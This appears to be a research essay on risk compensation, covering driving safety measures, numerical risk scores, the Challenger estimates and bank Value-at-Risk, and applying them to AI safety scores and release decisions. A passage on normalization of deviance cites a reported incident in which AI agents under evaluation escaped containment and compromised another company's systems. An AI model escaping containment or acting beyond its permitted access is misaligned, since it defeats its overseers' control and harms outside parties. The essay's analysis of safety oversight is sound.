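Wilde's best-known example is weaker evidence for his theory. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, deaths and injuries dropped sharply, then returned to their earlier level within about a year. Drivers clearly took more care while the roads felt strange. Once they got used to the change, the roads were about as dangerous as before, so almost any theory would predict a return to the old accident rate. The bonus scheme doesn't support his theory much either, since anyone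 who thinks drivers respond to money would expect it to work.

Most researchers reject the idea of a fixed target. Vrolix notes that the theory does not explain in detail how people set their target or how it could be measured. This makes the theory hard to refute, because any lasting fall in accidents could be attributed to a change in the target. It is also unclear how drivers would get the information they need, since few know their country's accident rate, let alone adjust their speed when it changes. The rate has not stayed constant either. US crash deaths per person fell by 26% between 1966 and 1987.

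In a driving simulator, Hoyes et al. (*Risk homeostasis theory*) found that people more than made up for a change in risk on particular driving behaviors when the task allowed it. This is good evidence that offsets above 100% can happen, but it doesn't establish that people return to the same level of risk everywhere.

### Anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels turning under hard braking, so the driver can still steer, and they usually shorten the stopping distance on wet roads. *Antilock Brake Systems and Risk of Different Types of Crashes in Traffic* (Evans, 1998) cites a prediction that fitting anti-lock brakes to every car in Germany could reduce severe crashes by 10 to 15%.

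The Munich trial tested anti-lock brakes on real roads. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without the brakes, so more cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. The two groups had about the same overall crash rate, so the offset was roughly 100% when measured by the number of crashes.

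The offset was probably smaller when measured by harm. Evans reports that the crashes the brakes seemed to cause were milder than the ones they prevented, so total harm probably fell. The German prediction covered only severe crashes, so comparing it with the trial's overall crash rate would not give a valid percentage for the offset. *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, which presents the trial, identifies six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating how much the brakes could do in certain conditions.

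A safety measure can also reduce harm less than expected without anyone choosing to take more risk. Evans found that on wet roads in five US states, cars with anti-lock brakes were 32% less likely to run into the car ahead but 30% more likely to be hit from behind. A car that stops in a shorter distance leaves less room for the car following it, even if both people drive carefully. Some drivers also misread how the pedal feels when the system switches on and take their foot off the brake. Researchers who attribute the whole gap between expected and actual safety to risk compensation will overstate how much people offset the measure.

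American drivers compensated less for anti-lock brakes than the Munich trial might suggest. In *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*, Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues (2001) measured the speed of passing cars at four highway sites in Ohio and used license plates to identify those with anti-lock brakes. Cars with the brakes were slightly faster at every site, but the difference was not statistically significant. The study covered only divided highways in daylight, and it did not compare how closely people followed the car ahead or how fast they took corners.

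Mazzae and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment on a closed course. Drivers who had learned about the benefits of anti-lock brakes and practiced braking hard drove faster than those with ordinary brakes. Drivers who heard the same explanation but did not practice were not significantly faster. In a separate national survey, 18% of drivers did not know whether their own car had anti-lock brakes. Experience with the brakes may explain much of the difference between Munich and Ohio, because taxi drivers learn what the brakes can do by driving all day, while commuters may never have felt them work.

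### Seat belt laws

The evidence on seat belts is better than the evidence on most other safety measures because US states passed seat belt laws at different times. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), studied all fifty states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They analysed deaths of car occupants separately from those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. A seat belt can't protect a pedestrian, so if belts make people drive less carefully, pedestrian deaths should rise.

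Cohen and Einav estimated the effect of seat belts on road deaths from the changes in belt use that followed new laws. They found that belts reduced deaths inside cars and had no statistically significant effect on deaths outside them. Simply comparing places would be misleading, because people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous, so places with more belt use have more deaths per mile both inside and outside cars. A comparison of AI companies would have the same problem, since the company with the most dangerous model may also have the most safeguards.

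Their results do not rule out a small offset. By a rough calculation from their figures, a 10% increase in belt use would have saved about 470 of the roughly 35,000 people who died inside cars each year. The margin of error around their estimate for people outside cars runs from a fall in deaths to a rise of about 2%, or 100 deaths a year. At worst, those deaths would have offset about a fifth of the lives saved, and the true share may well be zero.

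Cohen and Einav estimate that raising belt use from 68% to 90% would save 1,500 to 3,000 lives a year, while the federal government expected 5,536. They attribute the gap to how the government measured belt use. It used the rate among drivers in fatal crashes, whereas the national usage rate comes from observing ordinary traffic. This made the expected reduction in deaths too high, so entering these figures into the formula would overstate the offset, putting it between 46% and 73%.

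Two decades later, *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) reproduced these results and extended the data to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt reduced deaths inside cars by 5 to 9%. Most estimates showed no effect on deaths outside cars. But when states with larger populations were given more weight, three out of four estimates linked a switch to this stricter kind of law with more deaths outside cars, as risk compensation would predict.

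Some people seem to take more risks when they feel safer. In a Dutch experiment described in ISHN's *Does feeling safe make us more reckless*, people who habitually refused to wear seat belts wore them at the researchers' request and then drove faster, followed other cars more closely and braked later. People who refuse to wear seat belts are not typical drivers, though, and most people who buckle up because of a new law may respond much less.

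### Racing, football and medicine bottles

Racing drivers have a much stronger motive than ordinary drivers to take more risk when their equipment becomes safer. Driving recklessly might save a commuter a few minutes, but going slightly faster noticeably improves a racing driver's chance of winning. *Notes on risk compensation* cites two studies of NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, by Sobel and Nesbit (2007) and by Pope and Tollison (2010), as especially strong evidence of a large effect.

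However, people can change their behavior a lot and still offset only a small part of a safety measure's benefit. According to ISHN, American football players take more risks when they wear protective equipment but have far fewer injuries than they would without it. The equipment prevents more injuries than the rougher play causes, so the offset is below 100%.

In medicine, child-resistant caps have led to a dispute like the one over Peltzman's study, because parents who trust a cap might leave the bottle within a child's reach. Supporters of risk homeostasis have cited a study in which the caps did not reduce poisonings. But the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that the law requiring such packaging had prevented more than 700 child deaths from poisoning by aspirin and prescription drugs. If that estimate is even roughly right, any loss of caution among parents fell well short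 of cancelling the caps' benefit.

### Hedlund's four conditions

In a lecture published in 2000, Hedlund identified four conditions that make risk compensation more likely: people notice the safety measure, it affects them, they have a motive to take more risk, and they are free to change their behavior.

These conditions account for much of the evidence. Racing drivers meet all four. People notice a seat belt every time they put it on, but most have little to gain from driving more dangerously. Few drivers think about an energy-absorbing steering column, which is another reason to doubt that they fully offset the rules Peltzman studied. The conditions also suggest that a drug to prevent HIV would lead to more compensation than a bicycle helmet. Someone taking the drug may strongly want to stop using condoms and can easily do so, whereas a cyclist gains little from riding recklessly and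 can still break a leg.

An AI developer clearly meets the first condition, because it runs many of the tests itself and often knows the results before anyone else.

It also meets the second condition, but in an unusual way. A seat belt affects drivers by protecting their bodies, whereas a good safety score affects a developer mainly by removing a reason to delay a release or restrict access. Any people the score makes safer are mostly outside the company.

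The motive is strong: with rivals to keep up with, a developer is closer to a racing driver than to a commuter.

Whether the fourth condition holds depends on the decision. A chip shortage limits training but not access, so any response to a good score should appear first in decisions about access and autonomy. A firm release rule would also limit a company's freedom, unless the company can rewrite it.

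### Where driving is a poor guide

Drivers who take more risk may die in a crash, so even selfish drivers have a reason to limit that risk. But most of the harm from a serious AI failure would fall on people outside the company, so the public is in much the same position as the pedestrians in Peltzman's study.

Drivers also get feedback from near misses, other people's accidents and higher insurance premiums after their own. The Swedes who drove cautiously in 1967 took about a year to learn how dangerous the new arrangement was. AI developers can learn similarly from common, minor failures, such as a coding agent that deletes the wrong file. But they have no record of AI catastrophes to learn from, and the first could be irreversible. A developer whose tests make its system look safer than it is might therefore keep expanding the system's use without ever finding out.

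Researchers face the same difficulty. Cohen and Einav had fifteen years of data from a country with about 40,000 road deaths a year, but their results are consistent with both no offset and an offset of perhaps a fifth. Researchers studying catastrophic AI risks have no deaths to count.

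## How a number changes the judgement of decision-makers and users

People who decide how to use an AI system often learn how safe it is from a score, whereas drivers can feel better brakes for themselves. The score may influence decisions about the system in ways that have little to do with the safety it reports. A number is easier to compare than a description, it usually comes without a statement of its uncertainty, and it can let people feel that a procedure made the decision for them. There is strong evidence that people give numbers extra weight when comparing options, but the evidence that numbers shift responsibility is mostly indirect.

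### The extra weight people give to numbers

*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang, Kirgios and colleagues, 2024) reports 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants. People chose between two options, each better than the other in one respect. The researchers randomly varied which respect they described with a number and which with words, symbols or a bar. In one experiment, 1,000 people chose between a cheap hotel and a better-rated, more expensive one. When the ratings were numbers and the prices were rows of cash symbols, 51.6% chose the expensive hotel, compared with 33.0% when the prices were numbers and the ratings were rows of stars.

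In another experiment, 2,000 people chose which of two software engineers to promote. One was more likely to advance through the ranks, and the other was more likely to stay at the company. Participants who saw a verbal description also saw the percentage it stood for, such as 95% for "almost certain".

| What participants saw as a number | Share choosing the engineer more likely to advance |
|---|---|
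| Neither chance | 32.7% |
| Both chances | 27.9% |
| Only the chance of advancing | 44.2% |
| Only the chance of staying | 21.8% |

The difference between the top two rows is not statistically significant. Numbers distorted the choice only when one quality had a number and the other didn't.

A safety score could make a company more careful. Expected revenue is already a number, so managers may give too little weight to a model's dangers if these are described only in a few paragraphs. Putting a number on the dangers would help correct this. But some dangers are much easier to measure than others. Managers may give more weight to a low jailbreak rate than to a written warning that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even if the warning is more important. A bad score would also get extra weight, so scores lead to more risk-taking mainly when the measured dangers look less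 serious than the unmeasured ones.

Chang and colleagues think people give numbers this weight because numbers are easy to compare. To test this, they asked 2,000 people to choose between two city projects, one with greater benefits and one that was more efficient. With simple scores such as 75/100, the share choosing the more beneficial project was 9 percentage points higher when benefits were given as a number than when efficiency was. With awkward equivalents such as 51/68, the difference disappeared and if anything reversed.

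In a nationally representative sample of 602 Americans, mathematical skill made no detectable difference to the effect, and people who felt comfortable with numbers were more susceptible to it. Staff at AI companies are presumably very comfortable with numbers, so they may also be more susceptible. But the effect might be smaller in a release review, which involves experts and allows more time, because the study's participants made quick decisions about unfamiliar options.

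### What a single figure leaves out

If a developer runs 300 tests and sees no failures, the reported failure rate is 0%, but a system that fails 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 tests. Someone who sees only "0%" can't tell whether the developer ran 300 tests or 300,000. Before 2008, banks drew a similar false sense of security from Value-at-Risk, a single figure for likely losses.

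Reporting a range instead of a single number is worthwhile, but people still give numbers more weight than words. Chang and colleagues showed some participants a single restaurant price of $35 and others a range of $25 to $45, and both groups gave the price extra weight. Numbers can also influence people despite a warning. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) cites research in which a suggested number influenced people's estimates even after they were clearly warned that it was random.

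A range based on the number of tests also does not show whether the tests resemble real use. A chatbot might fail once in 1,000 test conversations but far more often with users who behave in ways its developer did not think to test.

### Stated accuracy and reliance on a model

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested what happens when a score raises confidence in a model without any gain in performance. The 1,994 participants predicted whether speed daters would want to see their dates again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. Some saw no accuracy figure, while others read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data.

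All these figures were true. The researchers had built four models and tested each on 500 other daters. But they then picked 40 cases on which all the models made the same predictions, so everyone received equally good advice.

People followed the model more often when its stated accuracy was 90% or 95% than when it was 60% or 70%. Those who saw no figure behaved much like those who saw 60% or 70%, so stating the accuracy increased trust only when the figure was high. The stated figure accounted for about 6% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. Halfway through, participants learned that the model had got 80% of the first 20 cases right. After that, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation, though its effect was still statistically significant. Paying people 10 cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

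In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After seeing the poor result, people followed the model no more when its stated accuracy was 90% than when it was 60%. After seeing the perfect result, they still followed it more when the stated accuracy was 90%. In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracies were further apart, at 50% and 90%, and the higher one led people to follow the model more even after the poor result. Seeing how a model performs therefore weakens the effect of a misleading accuracy figure but may not remove it.

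A user's own experience would do little to reveal that a safety score is misleading, because serious failures are rare. An agent that causes serious harm once in 10,000 actions on average has about a 90% chance of completing 1,000 actions without doing so, and an agent that causes it once in 100,000 has about a 99% chance. A user who has seen 1,000 harmless actions has therefore learned very little about which agent they have, and will probably keep relying on the published score.

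These experiments measured laypeople's trust in predictions about dating, and Yin and colleagues caution that much higher stakes might change the result. It is also reasonable to rely more on a model with a better record. The participants who read "95%" mistakenly assumed that the figure would hold for new cases, but they had little reason to doubt it.

### Whether a warning makes people feel less responsible

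A company that publishes a model's test results and its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards, may feel that it has done its duty. It may reason that users who know the danger and go ahead anyway are partly responsible. Experiments on financial conflicts of interest test a similar idea.

In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) had 147 students estimate the value of jars of coins. Some acted as advisers and could examine each jar closely. The others saw it only briefly from a distance and made an estimate after reading an adviser's suggestion. The jars were worth $18.16 on average. Advisers who earned more when the other student's estimate was accurate suggested an average of $16.48. Advisers who earned more when that estimate was high suggested an average of $20.16 if the other student didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if a note disclosed it.

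The students who read the note did not discount the advice enough to make up for this. Their average error was $6.69, compared with $5.14 for those who got biased advice without a warning. The two groups with a conflict of interest had only 43 advisers, but a follow-up with 261 people and real house prices produced the same pattern. The average suggestion was about $236,000 when the conflict was secret and $255,000 when it was disclosed.

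In 2019, Sah directly replicated the house study and again found that advisers gave more biased advice after disclosing the conflict. FORRT's *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, an entry in a database of replications, lists this replication as successful. Sah found little or no evidence that disclosure made the other participants less accurate, although the combined data from her study and the original showed that they earned less.

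The reason for the effect is less certain. Advisers may feel entitled to mislead someone who has been warned, which psychologists call moral licensing, or they may exaggerate because they expect the other person to discount what they say. Both explanations predict higher suggestions, so the higher suggestions alone can't show which is right. Moral licensing has also failed to replicate in other settings. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) tried three times to reproduce a well-known finding that people give less to charity after writing about their own good qualities, and found no such effect.

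Other researchers have found that disclosure can make advice less biased. According to Cain and Banker's review, this happened in experiments where advisers could build a reputation and the people they advised could punish them. Cain and Banker object that these experiments made dishonesty unrealistically easy to spot, because advisers knew the true value to within a narrow range and any suggestion outside it was plainly a lie. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection seems right for many real conflicts of interest, in which advisers are biased without knowing it.

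Both kinds of experiment are relevant to AI companies. If a developer invents a test result, an outside tester may catch it, and the threat of punishment could keep the developer honest. If the developer reports the result accurately but draws a generous conclusion about safety, outsiders will find it much harder to prove bias. *Nothing to Declare*, which reports three experiments with real money, found that disclosure can help when advisers can avoid conflicts of interest. An AI company can't easily avoid them, because it will always have a financial interest in its own models.

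### Feeling in control

Users may also take more risk because they feel in control. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) studied this with personal information, by asking 132 students to answer questions for a new campus website. Some learned that the site would publish everyone's profile, and others that it would publish a random half. The first group answered 80.8% of the intrusive questions and the second group only 61.5%, even though the second group's answers were half as likely to be published.

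Brandimarte and colleagues conclude that the lottery made students feel less in control and therefore more cautious. That is plausible, but students may also have found the lottery strange and trusted the website less.

Their third study tested something closer to a real safety feature. They asked 134 students about behavior such as stealing and drug use. For one group, answering a question automatically gave permission to publish the answer. The other groups could answer and then decide whether to allow publication. This extra protection increased publication by roughly 24 to 36 percentage points. In one group, every student also agreed to publish their gender, age and country of birth, which made them much easier to identify.

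Brandimarte and colleagues compare this to drivers becoming reckless when they wear seat belts. Evidence on seat belt laws gives little support to that comparison, but people answering a survey are freer to change their behavior than most drivers are. The studies measured how much students disclosed, not whether anyone was harmed as a result, so they can't show how much riskier behavior offsets a reduction in harm.

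An AI agent that asks for permission before it opens a user's email could have a similar effect. The user controls whether the agent gets access but has much less control over what it does afterwards. Someone reassured by the permission screen might grant access they would otherwise have refused.

### The Space Shuttle's failure estimates

Organizations have more time and expertise than the people in these experiments, but they can still trust a bad number. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman's appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, describes how NASA's managers and engineers disagreed about the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew. Managers put it at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, which would mean expecting to lose only one Shuttle in nearly 300 years of daily launches. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

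The managers had a better estimate available. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer at the launch site, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought that 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature designs, and that very careful work might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for crewed flights they relied on "engineering judgment" rather than numerical probabilities.

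So the figure of 1 in 100,000 probably expressed confidence the managers already had, rather than causing it. The same could happen at an AI company that wants to release a model and then produces a favorable risk rating. An observer would see a good rating followed by a release, even though the rating had no effect on the decision.

The Shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a vehicle before Challenger's last flight, but this record could not settle the disagreement. The table lists the estimates that Feynman collected for the main engines alone and adds the chance that the engines would cause no mission failure in 24 flights.

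| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure per flight | Chance of 24 flights without one |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall center | 1 in 300 | 92% |
| An independent engineer | 1 or 2 in 100 | 62% to 79% |

Even the most pessimistic engineer would have thought the engines likely to get through 24 flights. The engineers also disagreed widely, and those at the manufacturer were much more optimistic than those at Marshall. NASA had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights by the time the program ended in 2011, so the engineers who said 1 in 100 were roughly right about the overall risk.

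Numbers that measured the wrong thing also reassured NASA officials. Hot gas had eroded some of the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case to a depth of a third of the ring's radius. In a test, a ring had failed only after a cut one full radius deep, so officials said there was "a safety factor of three". Feynman pointed out that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so the erosion meant that the design had failed and there was no safety factor. The same would be true of a new bridge if a crack ran a third of the way through one of its beams.

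The rules for certifying the engines weakened in a similar way. At first, two sample engines each had to run without failure for twice as long as the period NASA wanted to certify. Then inspectors found cracks in turbine blades, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. NASA limited the blades to that time, which left no margin. Defenders of the new limit noted that one turbine had run for 3,800 seconds without cracks, and half of that, 1,900 seconds, was still above the limit. But two others that had run at least as long had 17 cracked blades between them.

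Finally, some argued that only a completely broken blade should count as a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. Feynman accepted that regular inspections might make this safe, but he doubted that NASA knew enough about how fast the cracks grew. Each change let managers say the engine met the certification rule, although the rule now guaranteed much less.

### Normalization of deviance

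The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this kind of drift the normalization of deviance. When an organization repeatedly breaks one of its own safety norms and nothing terrible happens, people come to see the practice as normal. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Vaughan found that the people who approved Challenger's launch sincerely believed it was safe.

This differs from risk compensation because it doesn't require any safety improvement. People had seen damaged O-rings survive, but the rings had not become better at resisting hot gas.

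*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies are vulnerable to the same process for four reasons. Pressure to launch shifts the burden of proof, so that people who want to delay must show that a system is unsafe. Past success gives false assurance. Information about dangers gets stuck in one part of the organization, as it did before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Outside oversight loses its independence, as it did before the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, when Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification on behalf of the US aviation regulator.

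Safety scores are most relevant to false assurance. If a model passes its tests and causes no disaster, the company may conclude that both the model and the tests are good. It may then require less evidence of safety for the next model, even though it is more capable. Barkett and colleagues recommend that developers produce new evidence of safety for each generation instead of relying on earlier releases.

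Their evidence that this is already happening is thin. They say they have no "smoking gun" and that their contribution is mainly conceptual. They note that safety researchers have left AI companies and that companies have revised their safety policies, but acknowledge that both facts are also consistent with organizations learning under difficult conditions. They cite OpenAI's report on a July 2026 incident in which agents under evaluation escaped containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident is evidence of danger, but it doesn't by itself show that OpenAI had come to regard such behavior as normal.

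The three historical cases can illustrate how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster, because Barkett and colleagues chose well-documented disasters. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found signs of drift in every industry it examined, including oil, aviation and healthcare. If drift is that common, many organizations must experience it without a catastrophe. AI companies are also more aware of the problem than NASA was, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

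They propose a way to test their theory. If companies are learning, their safety policies should change after new safety information appears. If companies are normalizing risk, their policies should change after competitive events, such as a rival's launch, and become more permissive over time. Researchers could check this using companies' published policies. The test would be least informative when a rival's launch and new safety information arrive at about the same time, because either could explain the change.

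## Value-at-Risk in banks before 2008

When the financial crisis began in 2007, banks had relied for more than a decade on a single risk figure, Value-at-Risk (VaR). A portfolio's VaR is the loss it should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level should lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in 100, or two or three days a year. Banks used VaR to limit the risks their traders took, to report to shareholders and, with regulators' permission, to work out how much capital they needed. Critics say it encouraged banks to take more risk. Showing how VaR could have this effect is much easier than showing how much of the risk-taking before 2008 it caused.

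### From a limit to a budget

The simplest way to calculate VaR assumes that daily returns follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Only 1% of days then fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. The standard deviation of daily returns is called volatility, so if the average return is close to zero,

VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × position

A trader with a VaR limit of $10 million can hold about $429 million of an asset with a daily volatility of 1%. The table shows what happens to this trader as the market changes.

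| Situation | Daily volatility | Position | One-day VaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | $429 million | $10 million |
| The market calms | 0.5% | $429 million | $5 million |
| The trader uses the spare room | 0.5% | $858 million | $10 million |
| Volatility jumps | 2% | $858 million | $40 million |
| The trader sells to get back under the limit | 2% | $215 million | $10 million |

The calmer market halved the measured risk, and the trader cancelled the reduction by doubling the position. With the original position, the jump in volatility would have raised VaR to only $20 million. With the doubled position, VaR is four times the limit, and the trader has to sell about $644 million of the asset, probably at a bad time.

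*Risk Management Failures* (Stulz, 2008) describes it as ordinary practice for a firm to cut its risk when the measure is above its tolerance and add risk when the measure is below it. Wilde thinks drivers adjust their risk in the same way, although the bank's target is written down and theirs is not.

Stulz explains in *Risk Management, Governance, Culture, and Risk Taking in Banks* that a bank makes money by taking profitable risks, so its shareholders lose if it takes too little risk as well as too much. Using the spare room under a VaR limit is therefore not a misuse of VaR, but it becomes dangerous when markets are only temporarily calm or when VaR misses an important risk. Stulz also notes that the best level of risk for shareholders may be too high for society, because a large bank's failure hurts many other people.

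### Selling insurance against rare losses

VaR marks where the worst 1% of days begin but doesn't measure how bad those days are. A trader can exploit this by selling insurance against rare events. For example, a contract might earn $10,000 a day but cost $100 million if a certain company defaults, which should happen on one trading day in 5,000, or about once in 20 years. The contract would bring in $2.5 million a year and cost an average of $5 million, so the bank should not sell it. But the trader has a 95% chance of getting through any one year without a default and collecting a bonus on the income.

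The contract's own VaR at the 99% level is zero, because it loses money on far fewer than 1% of days. Adding it to an unrelated portfolio with a VaR of $10 million raises the total to only about $10.02 million. If the bank estimates VaR from two years of past prices, and no default occurred in those years, the total may not rise at all.

Till Guldimann, who led the team that developed VaR at JPMorgan, thought something like this had happened across the industry. According to Joe Nocera's *Risk Mismanagement* (2009), an article on VaR's part in the financial crisis, banks began to pay managers for making profits with low measured risk. Managers responded by taking on many positions that produced small, steady gains and, very rarely, huge losses. Guldimann's example was the credit default swap, a contract that works like insurance against a borrower's default.

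This is closer to Goodhart's law than to risk compensation, because the managers were making the number look good rather than responding to a safer portfolio. But a bank could easily have both problems. If managers lower the reported VaR by moving risk into the worst 1% of days, the bank may treat the lower figure as room to take more risk.

### How VaR spread

In the late 1980s JPMorgan traded stocks, bonds, currencies and derivatives, and each desk measured its risk differently. Dennis Weatherstone, who became chairman, wanted to know how much risk the bank was taking overall. Guldimann's team took about seven years to work out an answer. Weatherstone then received a report at 4:15 every afternoon that compared each desk's estimated profit or loss with its risk.

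VaR also changed how JPMorgan decided which traders could take more risk. Before, when a trader asked for a higher limit, Guldimann could only ask around whether the person knew what they were doing. Once the bank set every limit in VaR, a trader who made more money with a lower VaR had a good case for a higher limit. This is a clear example of a good risk score leading to more exposure, and it was probably an improvement on asking around.

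JPMorgan began giving away its VaR method after clients asked about it at a conference in 1993. It formed a small group called RiskMetrics to teach the method, and later made the group a separate company. From 1997 the US Securities and Exchange Commission required large companies to report their market risk in figures, and VaR was one accepted way to do so. RiskMetrics grew from about a dozen risk-management clients to more than 600.

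In 1996 the Basel Committee, a group of banking supervisors from leading economies, allowed banks to use their own VaR models to calculate the capital they needed against trading losses. Under the rules in the Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to incorporate market risks* (1996), a bank had to estimate its VaR at the 99% level over ten trading days, using at least a year of data. It then had to hold capital equal to the previous day's VaR or three times its average VaR over the last 60 days, whichever was higher.

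Banks could convert a one-day VaR to ten days by multiplying it by the square root of ten, or about 3.16. A steady one-day VaR of $10 million became $31.6 million, and the bank needed about $95 million of capital. If volatility halved and stayed low for 60 days, the same position needed only about $47 million. The bank could then double its position without raising more capital, just as the trader did under the $10 million limit.

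The Committee did not think VaR was reliable enough to use without the multiplier of three. It warned that extreme price moves are more common than a normal distribution implies, that markets can change abruptly, and that models cannot adequately capture exceptional events. It added that a short data period could produce a very low risk measure if markets had been unusually stable. Many banks complained that the multiplier was too high.

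Even with the multiplier, banks had a reason to use their own models. The Basel Committee (1996) said in a press release later that year that these models would generally lead to lower capital requirements than its standard method. The Committee saw this as a proper reward for spreading risk and measuring it well. The rules thus rewarded banks for better measurement before anyone had seen how the models would perform in a major crisis.

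### Checking the figure against results

People can soon notice when a one-day VaR is wrong, unlike most claims about catastrophic risk. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) required banks to count the days on which they lost more than their VaR. It called these days exceptions and sorted the results into three zones.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 trading days | Meaning |
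|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | No sign of a problem |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | The model may be wrong, and the multiplier should usually rise |
| Red | 10 or more | The model is almost certainly wrong |

The multiplier could rise to four. An accurate model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 days and falls in the green zone about 89% of the time. A model that covers only 97% of days, rather than 99%, still falls there about 13% of the time. The Committee chose three zones because no single pass mark could reliably separate good models from bad ones. It still requires banks that use their own models to backtest them.

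A more serious weakness of counting exceptions is that it ignores their size. Stulz imagines a bank with a one-day VaR of $100 million whose losses exceed that figure on one day in 100, as often as they should, but reach $10 billion on that day. The bank would pass the usual tests. A good backtest is also a poor guide to the following year if markets change. The Swiss bank UBS had no exceptions in 2006 and 29 in 2007.

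### Larger losses in the worst cases

A VaR limit can make the worst losses larger even when the VaR figure is correct. Basak and Shapiro showed this in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (2001), using a mathematical model of an investor who wants the best return but must keep the chance of a large loss below a set level.

In one example, an investor starts with the equivalent of $100 and must have a 99% chance of ending the year with at least $90. The investor meets this limit by, in effect, buying insurance against moderately bad markets. The investor leaves the very worst markets uninsured because insuring against them costs the most and the limit allows a 1% chance of failure. Paying for the insurance leaves the investor with less money in every uninsured case, including the worst ones.

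In this example, the same investor without the limit would end below $90 about 28% of the time and would have about $45 or less in the worst 1% of cases. With the limit, the investor ends below $90 only 1% of the time, but has about $40 or less in those cases. The limit reduces the average shortfall below $90 across all cases from about $5.10 to $0.55.

So the limit makes the investor much safer by most measures but slightly less safe in the worst cases. Across the settings Basak and Shapiro tried, losses in those cases were 1 to 10% larger than without a limit. That increase matters more for a bank than for a private investor, because a bank's worst losses are the ones most likely to bring down other firms.

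Basak and Shapiro recommend limiting the expected size of losses instead of their probability. In many of their realistic examples, losses in the worst cases were two to ten times larger under a VaR limit than under this alternative. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2013), in *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management Using Options*, later found that the problem shrinks when investors expect sudden jumps in prices, because they then insure against more of the bad cases. *On the equivalence between Value-at-Risk- and Expected Shortfall-based risk measures* (2020) finds that when a company's decision-makers care only about what is left after debts, limiting the average loss beyond VaR can lead to the same choices as limiting VaR itself, so a better measure may not fix bad incentives.

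### Leverage and measured risk

Banks borrowed more when their measured risk was lower. Adrian and Shin (2014), in *Procyclical Leverage and Value-at-Risk*, studied leverage, the ratio of a bank's assets to its equity (the owners' stake). If a bank always kept its equity equal to its VaR, it could double its leverage when the measured risk of each dollar of assets halved. At the five big Wall Street investment banks, leverage was about 30 to 40% higher when measured risk was half as large.

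If the lower VaR caused all of that extra borrowing, the banks offset roughly 30 to 40% of the fall in their VaR relative to equity. That is a large response, but we can't tell from the data whether VaR caused it. Adrian and Shin theorize that lenders limit a bank's borrowing by refusing to finance it when its chance of failure is too high. Lenders can see that a market has become dangerous without looking at a bank's VaR.

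The evidence also comes mostly from the bust. Between 2001 and early 2007, measured risk at the eight large banks in Adrian and Shin's charts stayed within a narrow band, so the banks had little change to respond to. Their average leverage rose only slightly until March 2008 and then collapsed during the rest of the year. This is good evidence that banks cut back when risk rises, but weaker evidence that low VaR figures had encouraged them to expand.

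### Many banks with one measure

A bank that sells assets to get back under its VaR limit can make the market riskier for others. If several banks hold similar assets, their sales push prices down and volatility up, which raises everyone's VaR and leads to more sales. Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand warned about this feedback in *Asset price dynamics with value-at-risk constrained traders* (2001), six years before the crisis. Ordinary risk models treat price movements as something the bank can't affect. In the paper's simulations, prices were lower when traders used such models than when they did not.

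Economists disagree about how harmful the effect is. Basak and Shapiro found that VaR limits make markets calmer when prices are high and more volatile when they are low. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg, in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices*, found that the limits tend to reduce volatility but can have an undesirable effect on extreme losses. *Endogenous Defaults, Value-at-Risk and the Business Cycle* identifies conditions under which a VaR rule makes banks' leverage move against the economic cycle and softens shocks to lending.

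The feedback also requires VaR to react quickly, but it reacted slowly in 2007. O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied the daily figures of five large US banks in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*. VaR rose at all five during the crisis, but only over months, so O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that it could have produced the strong feedback that the models predict.

### Too cautious, then too low

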